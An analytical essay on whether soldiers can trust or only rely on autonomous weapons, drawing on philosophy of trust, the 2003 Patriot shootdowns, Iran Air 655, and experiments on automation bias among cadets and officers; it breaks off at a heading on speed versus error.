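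But restraint in tests only gives the commander better behaviour to predict, and she still has no way to predict what the weapon will do outside the conditions tested. People are also less opaque than Wood suggests. The colonel can't see into the captain's head, but they share a language, their training and the experience of being human, and she can ask him what he would do if the enemy found a ford. Designers can make a system explain itself too, though Wood warns that such explanations may mislead and that they help only users who already trust the system. The premise looks sound for present weapons but less secure as a claim about every possible machine. The philosopher Karen Jones held that people can only rely on machinery but allowed that they could trust artificial agents, though her examples of such agents were firms and government bodies.

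Whether the conclusion permits using a weapon depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. Software that tells tanks from lorries may be predictable enough over an empty stretch of front for ten minutes, but may not be over a town for six hours. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* reaches a compatible view, that unreliability affects how, when and where forces may use these weapons but does not support a blanket verdict on them. The argument does rule out ordering a weapon to guard a sector all day and attack whatever threatens the brigade, because deciding what counts as a threat means interpreting the commander's purposes.

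Diplomats have mostly stayed within similar limits. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control* (2022), observes that regulatory discussions focus on people's ability to constrain what AI-driven systems do and hardly mention trust in the systems themselves.

### Bradley's stone and sling

Many commanders would say that reliability is all they have ever asked of a weapon. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, expressed this view at a conference in Tampa in May 2026. *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’* (White and Schogol, 2026) reports him saying that the first person to throw a stone from a sling needed confidence that it would hit the intended target. Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* quotes him extending the same need for confidence to the bow, the machine gun, the Tomahawk cruise missile, drones and AI-driven targeting.

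Gunners can rely on artillery shells that understand nothing about the purpose of a barrage, because they know how widely the shells scatter and keep the fire a set distance from their own infantry. If engineers could describe an autonomous weapon's errors with the same certainty, a commander could plan around them, and talk of goodwill and commitment would make nobody safer. Understanding a commander's purpose doesn't guarantee safety either, since the Rangers at Khowst knew exactly what their commander wanted and still fired on their own side.

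The comparison fits less well when the weapon selects its own target. A slinger has already chosen whom to hit and needs to know only whether the stone will get there. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has chosen only an area and a kind of object, so to be confident about where the force will land, she must also be confident about how the software will classify things it has never encountered. Gunners can measure the physical causes of shell scatter in advance, but recognition errors are harder to predict because they vary with light, weather and camouflage, and because the enemy is trying to cause them.

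Besides arguing from reliability, Bradley insisted that there would always be a human in the loop, said that machines cannot be held accountable, and warned that no machine can predict the uncertainties of war. He also doubted that more than a very few systems on today's battlefields, if any, ran true AI on the weapon itself. A human who approves each strike has chosen the target, as a slinger does. Together, his remarks make a good case for relying on precise weapons but a much weaker one for letting them choose targets.

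The public may not accept reliability as the only standard. Everett and colleagues report that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral than humans, even though the weapons could be more efficient.

SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* contrasts Bradley's speech with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's drive to adopt AI faster. Hegseth wants the Pentagon free to use it in any lawful way. In January he told SpaceX employees that he would reject models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The Pentagon has labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, after a contract dispute in which the company raised concerns about fully autonomous armed drones and mass surveillance.

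Hegseth objects to companies restricting lawful uses, while Bradley was describing what a commander has to know before using a weapon, so the two do not directly contradict each other. But commanders learn what they need to know mainly from testing, and haste leaves less time for tests. Bradley said his command tests its AI tools before deploying them and that current trials and standards would continue.

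Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the public underestimates how cautious the US military is, since commanders want to avoid friendly fire and misidentification as well as destroy targets. Danks told Increment that Western militaries hold the person who deployed a weapon responsible if it fails, which gives that person a strong reason not to use one they don't trust. This incentive works best when the person who will take the blame also sets the timetable, but here the Pentagon's leaders are pushing for speed and a unit commander would answer for the strike.

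### Trust in the people who made it

When a paratrooper says that he trusts his parachute, he may mean that he trusts the person who packed it. Trusting a weapon can likewise mean trusting the people who designed, tested and fielded it, while relying on the weapon itself.

This avoids the philosophers' objection, because those people do have purposes and commitments. A manufacturer promises that its drone meets a specification, and a test officer signs a report. If they hid a failed trial, the soldiers who used the drone could rightly feel betrayed. Baier's definition of trust already covers firms and nations. The approach also makes sense of a claim in *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) that defence forces need the public and allies to have confidence in their autonomous systems. Most people in both groups will never go near such a weapon, so they can only be judging the institutions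 behind it.

Hawley herself doubted that people can trust an institution rather than just rely on it. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) sets out her reasons and adds arguments to support them. One is that the anger at BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed 11 workers, resembles anger at a broken machine, because a corporation has no feelings and can't suffer at the thought of those it has harmed. Bennett finds some merit in this argument but still argues that people can trust groups, because groups hold commitments and can act on them.

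He describes three ways residents can find out whether a local factory is polluting the water. They can believe the company's public statements, read the evidence it submits to the regulator, or test the water themselves. Only the first requires them to take the company at its word. A brigade that receives a new drone can likewise believe the maker's assurances, read the test reports, or run its own trials, and it would be unwise to rely on the assurances alone.

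Trust in a weapon's makers can justify relying on it heavily, but only as far as the makers' own knowledge goes. The person who packed a parachute knows nearly everything about the jump that depends on packing, but an engineer who tested a drone on a range cannot vouch for how it will classify vehicles in a town she has never seen. She can honestly promise results under stated conditions, and somebody at the front then has to judge whether those conditions hold. RUSI adds that better data and clearer explanations will not secure trust by themselves, and that military organisation, command structures and leadership must also change.

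### Handlers

The specialist handler that Roff and Danks suggest would be that person. Wood develops the idea further, proposing that armies start by treating opaque AI systems as they treat dogs. He reasons that dogs, like these systems, can learn complicated tasks and perform them reliably, but sometimes do something else and can't be relied on to show why. Armies have long used dogs in war despite these limits.

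They manage this through familiarity, which Wood thinks matters more than technical knowledge. Owners often trust their pet more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about animal behavior. Pilots and tank commanders develop a similar feel for their machines, and sense that something is wrong before they can say what. People who are familiar with a machine also learn how it does its job, which they couldn't learn just from knowing that it is reliable. For example, a Labrador that has learned to retrieve on hunts and one that has learned to guide a blind person will both reliably fetch on command, but the hunting dog runs straight for the object, while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe.

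Wood's proposal would require much more from an army than a short course for operators. Handlers would join while engineers were still training the system, learn what data it was using, watch it make mistakes and try hard to trick it. During operations, they would decide whether it was safe and lawful to let the system act, and would halt a strike that endangered too many civilians, even if an officer had ordered the task. Afterwards, they would help diagnose faults. Wood thinks an army cannot simply buy an AI system and expect it to obey, just as it cannot with a trained dog.

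Wood presents this as a sketch, and the evidence for it is thin. No trial yet compares handlers with ordinary operators. He concedes in a footnote that familiarity does not automatically make someone good at predicting behaviour, since owners are not always the best judges of what their animals will do next. A handler's gut feeling could be confident and wrong, especially in places unlike those where the two have trained.

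Wood acknowledges that the comparison also has limits. Armed forces may network their AI systems, so that one fault spreads across many weapons, whereas one dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. A handler may also anticipate the fear or frenzy that makes a dog err, while software that errs because of bad data, jamming or sabotage may give no outward sign.

Soldiers can also become attached to robots, which is a risk because militaries use them partly to lose machines instead of people. One bomb-disposal soldier came to a repair shop in tears with a wrecked robot and asked whether the staff could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

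Wood nevertheless wants handlers to view AI systems as collaborators, whether or not the systems are agents. This seems the weakest part of his case. Handlers should expect surprises, but they can do that without pretending the system is a teammate. Everett and colleagues also cite evidence that people apply social rules to machines anyway.

### Five cases

A landmine's mechanism is as predictable as any weapon's, since it explodes when something presses on it hard enough, but nobody can predict who will step on it, perhaps years later. Bradley's standard therefore excludes landmines, because the soldier who lays one has no confidence about whom it will harm. Perfect manufacturing and long experience with mines don't solve this problem, because commanders need to predict a weapon's effects on people, and a dependable mechanism doesn't make that possible.

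Handlers trust trained dogs that have no grasp of a military plan. This is consistent with the argument against trusting machines, because handlers give dogs only the kind of limited task that the argument allows for machines. No army asks a dog to decide which house to raid. The handler chooses when to release it, stays close, and knows that the worst it can do is maul someone. If armies treated autonomous weapons the same way, they would keep the weapons on short missions near the people in charge of them.

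A crew can use a warship's automatic missile defence without thick trust, because few other objects approach a ship the way an incoming missile does. They can also supervise it without destroying any such trust, though supervision would be odd between friends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone who promises to trust a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follows him has stopped trusting him. The crew's judgement still matters, because they have to notice when airliners or friendly aircraft make the automatic mode unsafe.

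A new private may well be less predictable than the missile defence, because nobody in the unit has seen him under fire. On Hawley's account, it still makes sense to trust or distrust him from the first day, because he has taken on a soldier's commitments. A sergeant may even give him an important job before he has earned it, in the hope that being trusted will make him trustworthy, which philosophers call therapeutic trust. Software may improve with practice, but not because someone showed confidence in it. The sergeant still will not give the private unrestricted discretion over lethal force. Understanding a commander's purposes is necessary for that much discretion but not sufficient.

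An allied unit understands those purposes but may not share them. Its government may have forbidden it to attack across a certain line. A commander can rely on the allies to hold her flank because they would otherwise be surrounded, much as Baier's shopper can rely on a shopkeeper's desire for profit. If the allies have promised to stay, she can also trust them, and they can betray her. Baier thought the special danger of trusting people is that they can pass off ill will as an honest mistake. A simple target-recognition program has no ill will to hide, which is an advantage over some allies, but an enemy who tampers with the program can reintroduce that danger.

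### When the software changes

Each of these ways of justifying reliance assumes that a weapon still behaves as it did when the unit learned to rely on it. That holds for a rifle and, within limits, for a dog, but it may not hold for a weapon that receives software updates or keeps learning in the field. Roff and Danks separate planning from learning. A weapon can make flexible plans with software that never changes. If drones also learn from experience, two from the same crate may behave differently after a month in different sectors.

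An update weakens the evidence that a system is reliable, because the earlier tests were run on a different version. Suppose a unit has watched a system classify 300 test objects without a mistake. A system with a 1 per cent error rate would do this only about once in 20 attempts, so the unit can be fairly sure that the true rate is below 1 per cent. After an update, the unit has time for only 30 trials, and the system again makes no mistakes. A system with a 10 per cent error rate would do this about 4 times in 100, so the new trials alone show only that the error rate is probably below 10 per cent. The earlier results are still useful evidence if the update was small, but the unit may not know what the programmers changed.

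An update can also make the software more accurate and still do harm. Suppose the old version mistakes 5 of every 100 civilian vehicles for military ones, nearly always tractors in snow. The crew know this and catch 4 of the 5 mistakes. The new version makes only 3 mistakes per 100, but they involve buses at dusk. The crew do not expect these and catch only 1, so the number of mistakes that get past them doubles from 1 to 2.

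In the delegation model, uncertainty about an unfamiliar captain could be reason enough not to delegate to him. An update can make a commander similarly uncertain about a familiar weapon, even if the weapon now performs better on average.

Even if commanders trust a weapon's makers, somebody has to test and certify each software release, because the officer who certified one version has made no commitment about the next. British policy requires continuous assessment of military AI throughout a system's life, according to the Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice*. Certifying a release in an afternoon provides little assurance, but if the process takes months, soldiers fight with outdated software.

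The problem is most acute for handlers. An update can change every drone in a brigade overnight, including behavior that handlers spent a year getting to know. A dog also changes as it learns, but slowly and usually in its handler's company. Wood suggests giving handlers a say in how engineers retrain or reprogram a system that has made mistakes in the field. This is sensible, but it gets harder when hundreds of handlers share one program and want different things from it.

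Refusing updates would restore the old confidence only briefly, because the enemy changes too. A recognition system that worked well in spring may fail against new decoys in autumn, even though nobody has changed its code. A unit could keep the old version until it had trained with the new one, and the makers could state which kinds of error they expected to change. But both steps take time, and if the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a unit may receive the next version before it has finished learning this one.

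## Matching trust to reliability: accidents and experiments

Soldiers can trust a weapon too much or too little, and either mistake can get people killed. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a person or system is in the current conditions. The engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See developed this idea in a 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, which military AI researchers still cite.

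### Too much trust and too little

Lee and See treated trust as an attitude, which people may or may not act on. In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had already named two mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is relying on automation more than it deserves, as when a crew fires because its screen shows a missile, without checking anything else. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when a crew mutes an alarm after several false warnings and then misses a real attack.

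Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt, leads to misuse. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output when it is better than the alternative, leads to disuse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that automation bias can make people fail to act as well as act wrongly. An analyst may make an error of commission by approving a strike on a tractor because software labelled it a tank, or an error of omission by overlooking a real tank because the software never flagged it.

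Trust that is right on average can still be wrong in particular conditions. Lee and See used "resolution" for how closely a person's trust follows changes in what a system can do. Suppose an analyst identifies vehicles correctly 90 per cent of the time in clear weather but only 60 per cent of the time in fog, while infrared software manages 80 per cent in both. If the weather is clear half the time, she will be right 75 per cent of the time by always trusting herself, and 80 per cent by always trusting the software. If she trusts herself in clear weather and the software in fog, she will be right 85 per cent of the time. To do that, she has to know how fog affects each of them.

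### Why calibration is hard in war

People usually adjust their trust by comparing what they expected with what happened. In war they often can't, because they may never reach the wreckage. If software picks the wrong target one time in ten, even a unit that inspects ten wrecks has about a one in three chance of finding no mistakes. The unit may also learn of an error only months later, or mistake a burnt-out vehicle for a tank because it expected to find one.

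Officers get even less feedback on excessive caution. If an officer rejects a recommendation to strike a vehicle and it drives away, she may never learn whether the software was right. She could keep rejecting good advice for the whole campaign without seeing a reason to stop.

Lushenko (2026) notes in *AI, trust, and the war room* that users also sometimes trust AI because they have watched others rely on it. He expects this social pressure to be strong in armed forces, where leaders set the culture. A whole unit might therefore trust a system whose reliability none of its members has checked.

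Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, argues in *Trust in the Machine* that peacetime training teaches sailors to trust human judgement over the machine, while in wartime their survival may depend on doing the opposite. In her fictional opening scene, a US destroyer sails near a disputed reef with Aegis, its automatic missile defence, set to wait for an operator's permission. Supersonic missiles appear, the crew have less than five seconds to respond, and the ship is lost. The scene shows how disuse of automation could sink a ship, but she assumes that Aegis would have identified the missiles correctly. Requiring an operator's permission would also protect an airliner that Aegis had mistaken for a missile.

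### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The crew sent the aircraft an electronic "identification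 friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, and it didn't reply. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base happened to fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

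The missing IFF reply must have seemed to confirm the danger, but the computer already counted a lack of reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A crew that treated the silence as separate confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The aircraft used two kinds of IFF code, and the missile battery had not loaded one of them.

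The battery was also operating autonomously, which here means that it lacked full links to its headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. Its communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider air traffic picture, which might have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft once its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and paid too little attention to Iraq's actual weapons and to false alarms.

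A Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its position. As at Khowst, the agreeing reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched. The military's summary did not explain why so many operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

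The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. The board called this a substantial success. But in the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Crews were running a largely automatic system, designed for heavy missile attacks, where there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

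That ratio affects how often a missile symbol is correct. Software might detect every enemy missile but mistake one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 friendly flights and 9 missiles, it would produce 41 false alarms and 9 correct ones, so only 18 per cent of its missile symbols would be real. In a war with 500 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the same software would produce one false alarm and 500 correct ones. A crew would be right to doubt the symbol in the first war and trust it almost completely in the second.

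Patriots engaged two friendly aircraft out of 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which is a far better record than one mistake in 1,000. But Patriots engaged only eleven missiles and aircraft in total, so nearly one in five of their targets was friendly. The second figure is more useful to an officer deciding how far to trust the next alarm.

Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado shooting. The crew trusted the machine too much, but they had little evidence that it was wrong, and they were doing what the Army had taught them to do. Their training, rules and computer were all designed for a different war, so they could hardly judge for themselves how far to trust the system. The case fits a general argument by Kahn and colleagues that when standard procedures require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions in the organisation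 and not with an operator's psychology.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. This would have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado if they had also had a better view of the traffic and some practice with false alarms. Without these, they would have been no better able to judge how to use the added control.

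### Iran Air Flight 655

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had better information than the Patriot crew but still shot down the wrong aircraft. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian patrol boats when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas on a routine flight to Dubai along a commercial airway. According to *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655*, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight nautical miles from the ship. All 290 people on board died.

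The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported the findings of the official inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The plane was flying slowly and climbing, but the crew misread the computer's data on its altitude, speed and bearing and concluded that it was descending at fighter speed, possibly to attack. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch based on this misreading. Fogarty thought that stress from the fight with the boats, along with "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data", might have played a major role.

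Kahn and colleagues cite the shooting as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do, writing that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. But according to the findings reported by the Los Angeles Times, the crew misread the display, which is a different error from rejecting it. Rogers's crew seem to have believed that they were acting on the system's output. If so, more trust in Aegis would not have saved the airliner, because they would have trusted the same misreading.

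In response, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify the displays showing critical information about approaching targets and test Aegis operators' psychological readiness for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the mistakes did not amount to negligence, and no one faced discipline.

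Earlier tests would not have revealed the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that government auditors, in a report released shortly before the inquiry's findings, had criticized operational tests of Aegis for lacking the stress that crews would face in combat. A system can pass every such test and still fail in use, because the tests mostly measure what the machine does, while results in combat also depend on how frightened people interpret what it does. The weapon's peacetime record was accurate in a narrow sense, but it did not describe how the ship and crew performed together.

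The two accidents suggest that simple advice about trust is inadequate. A warning to rely less on the computer might have made the Patriot crew hesitate long enough to save the Tornado. But the computer on the Vincennes had the correct data, and someone needed to look at it again. Both crews feared for their lives and expected an attack, which probably made an innocent aircraft look hostile.

Naval crews still make such mistakes. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, during operations against the Houthis in Yemen, and a second jet had a near miss. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic, and says a volley of Houthi drones and missiles that came earlier than expected had put extra stress on the crews and their equipment.

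### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Inquiries explain particular accidents, but they can't show how often people accept bad advice, because nobody convenes an inquiry when a crew correctly ignores a false alarm. Experiments can count both the bad advice people accept and the bad advice they reject. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on military identification in 2022 and published it in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

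Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by checking the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

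Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that people with the least background in AI leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion, while automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. Few participants knew much about AI, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about it correctly.

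In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9 per cent. These rates are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time (plus or minus about four percentage points) and the public 18.2 per cent (plus or minus about three). The cadets' figure is based on only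 20 mistakes, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cadets also paid more attention to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. The matched members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets. In Lee and See's terms, the cadets' trust had better resolution, although in this experiment the description did not indicate whether the advice was right.

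The results on algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and infer that both groups were much more likely to dismiss good advice than to follow bad advice. But they appear to count participants as rejecting advice whenever they didn't switch to it, even if they had already given the same answer. The cadets had AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds. If it was correct in about half of them, the 229 rejections would make up almost nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so it is much more likely that many of them already agreed with the advice than that they dismissed it so often. The experiment therefore provides decent evidence about automation bias but little about algorithm aversion.

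It also can't show that the cadets were well calibrated overall. Advice that is right only half the time is no better than tossing a coin, so in the easier rounds participants did best by checking the picture and ignoring the adviser, which the cadets were good at. If a targeting system were right 95 times in 100, an officer who ignored it as readily as the cadets ignored their adviser might do worse than one who always obeyed it.

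Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The two surveys took place three years apart, during which chatbots made AI familiar to many young people. The cadets all came from one American institution, while the public sample covered nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did received a little course credit. In the combined sample, knowing more about AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. This counts against the simplest explanation, that lessons about AI protected the cadets, but general military training or West Point's choice of whom to admit might have protected them.

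### What officers and the public say

Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, studied what officers say they would trust. In October 2023 he asked senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Each officer read nine scenarios that randomly varied the technology's features, results and governing rules, and rated their trust in each on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. In a 2024 commentary for the Brookings Institution, he says nearly 100 officers gave usable answers and calls them a convenience sample.

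Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The officers also trusted fully manual systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the system carried out strikes. One officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95 per cent accurate if no human could be held accountable.

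Civilian deaths affected trust the most. Trust fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the highest death tolls, and Lushenko estimates that going from the lowest toll to the highest lowered trust by 0.31 when other features stayed the same. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology made no clear difference. This is a little surprising, because governments often justify military AI by pointing to their rivals.

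These ratings probably measure approval as well as trust. International rules may make a weapon more acceptable, but they don't by themselves make it better at identifying targets. An officer might expect a weapon to work as described and still give it a low score because she objects to the deaths it causes. The study is also weak evidence about strategic decisions, which Lushenko presents as its subject, because its scenarios describe a technology used in battle. He argues that officers apply similar standards at every level of war, but the experiment doesn't test this.

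He repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 university students training to become officers. They were more willing than the senior officers to work with AI and to accept less accurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission. This can be consistent with the caution of the West Point cadets, because a person can say in a survey that an imperfect system is worth having and still check its advice when an aircraft appears on the screen. The West Point cadets reported slightly more trust in AI than the public did, and followed its mistakes less often.

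Soldiers' stated trust may also fall as danger increases. In an earlier study that Lushenko discusses, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. The respondents preferred aircraft with pilots on board to drones when friendly troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings.

Public opinion is even less closely tied to reliability, since few people know anything about how these systems perform. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey asked about six lethal and non-lethal uses of military AI with different levels of automation. People supported non-lethal uses more than lethal ones, and support fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous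 lethal force had the least support in every country.

Respondents' general view of AI predicted their answers best. Those who thought AI benefited society supported its military uses more, as did those with hawkish views on foreign policy. People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mainly objected to fully autonomous lethal force and differed less from other respondents on the other uses. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they thought their country needed it against dangerous rivals. Someone could hold any of these views without knowing how often a weapon errs, so the survey measures what the public might permit but not whether its trust matches the weapons' reliability.

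None of these studies reproduces combat. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey leaves out the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. The aircraft task gave participants ten seconds, much less than the minute the Patriot crew had. But participants lost nothing if they called an enemy aircraft friendly, whereas the Patriot crew thought they might die if they held fire. A cadet who resists bad advice in a survey may not resist it when doing so feels more dangerous than following it.

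The studies also don't measure how well people and machines perform together. In the aircraft experiment, participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, and the advice was useless on average. The results therefore can't show whether AI would help a competent analyst. Lushenko cites other research in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. That would be a serious problem for armies that expect a human check to add safety, but it needs testing on soldiers doing military tasks.

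### What might improve calibration

The most obvious way to fill the gaps in the Patriot crews' training is to have crews practice with systems that fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. People who rarely see a mistake apparently stop looking for one. Instructors can plant errors in exercises to keep operators alert without making the weapon itself less accurate.

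Choosing how many failures to plant is difficult. If a simulator gives false alarms in a third of its rounds and the real system does so once in a thousand, crews may learn to distrust the real system. If the simulator copies the true rate, most crews will finish the course without seeing a failure. Instructors could show many failures and tell trainees that failures are rarer in service, but the studies described here do not test whether crews would remember this under attack.

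Displaying uncertainty could help people know when to look more closely. The West Point cadets responded to a simple statement about how much testing an adviser had undergone, but the comparable members of the public did not, so a display may work only for users who know how to interpret it. The displayed certainty must also fit the conditions. In the earlier calculation, a computer that assumed a heavy missile attack would label its alarms 99.8 per cent certain, even over Iraq, where only 18 per cent of them would be real. A crew that matched its confidence to the display would then be far too confident.

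Explanations of a system's output have a mixed record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI. The Tornado case suggests why explanations can have this effect. A truthful explanation would have told the crew that the object fitted the profile of an anti-radiation missile and had not answered its IFF challenge, which would have made firing seem more reasonable.

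An independent check would have helped them more, such as a second radar picture from headquarters or a reminder of the return routes friendly aircraft were using. Such checks need working communications and enough time, and people catch fewer mistakes when they hurry. When a missile is seconds from impact, an independent human check may be impossible, so designers have to decide in advance how much evidence the system needs before it fires.

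Exercises with degraded systems let crews practise without their data links, or with an IFF that fails. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked its communications equipment, and tests of Aegis had lacked realistic stress, so both cases support more such practice. Exercises can also reveal faults before they kill anyone. But the Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF used by American and allied aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. Its members said they were puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. The exercises had shown the armed forces how unreliable the equipment was, but they still relied on it when they went to war.

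## Weighing speed against the risk of error

Even a well-trained crew with good equipment often has to choose between acting on what it knows and waiting to learn more. If it waits, it may catch a mistake, but the target may escape or an incoming missile may hit. AI makes the choice harder because software can complete most of the kill chain in seconds, while the person checking its work still needs minutes.

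### The case for speed

Some targets are exposed only briefly. Suppose a rocket launcher fires and drives off within ten minutes. If a brigade needs half an hour to find it, approve a strike and aim its guns, the shells will land after the launcher has left, and it will fire again from somewhere else. The people killed by its next salvo will have died because the decision was slow, but no inquiry will attribute their deaths to the delay.

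Attackers can also launch more missiles than people can consider one at a time. If ten missiles appear 30 seconds away from a ship and the operator needs six seconds to approve each shot, five will arrive before the operator gets to them. Armed forces accepted this argument for automatic defences decades ago. Besides Aegis and Patriot, they have fielded the Phalanx gun, which protects ships at close range (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Hands on the Trigger*, 2026).

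Requiring human approval for each strike also requires a working radio link. An enemy who jams the link can block every strike that needs approval, but a drone that can select targets on its own can still attack.

The enemy may also decide faster. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster keeps presenting the other with new situations. A gun crew that takes five minutes to fire and move is fairly safe from an enemy who needs ten minutes to locate and hit it, but not from one who needs three. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe the hope that AI will make this loop faster and better, since software can process more information than a commander and doesn't need sleep.

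People can't carefully review everything that armed forces collect. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company collects in a single day. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that before such software people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that rate, a ten-hour job includes 18 minutes of analysis. If software gathered the data almost instantly, analysts could think for a full hour and still finish nine hours sooner. Saving time on data gathering is the best argument for speed, because it doesn't require anyone to check less.

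### An illustrative calculation

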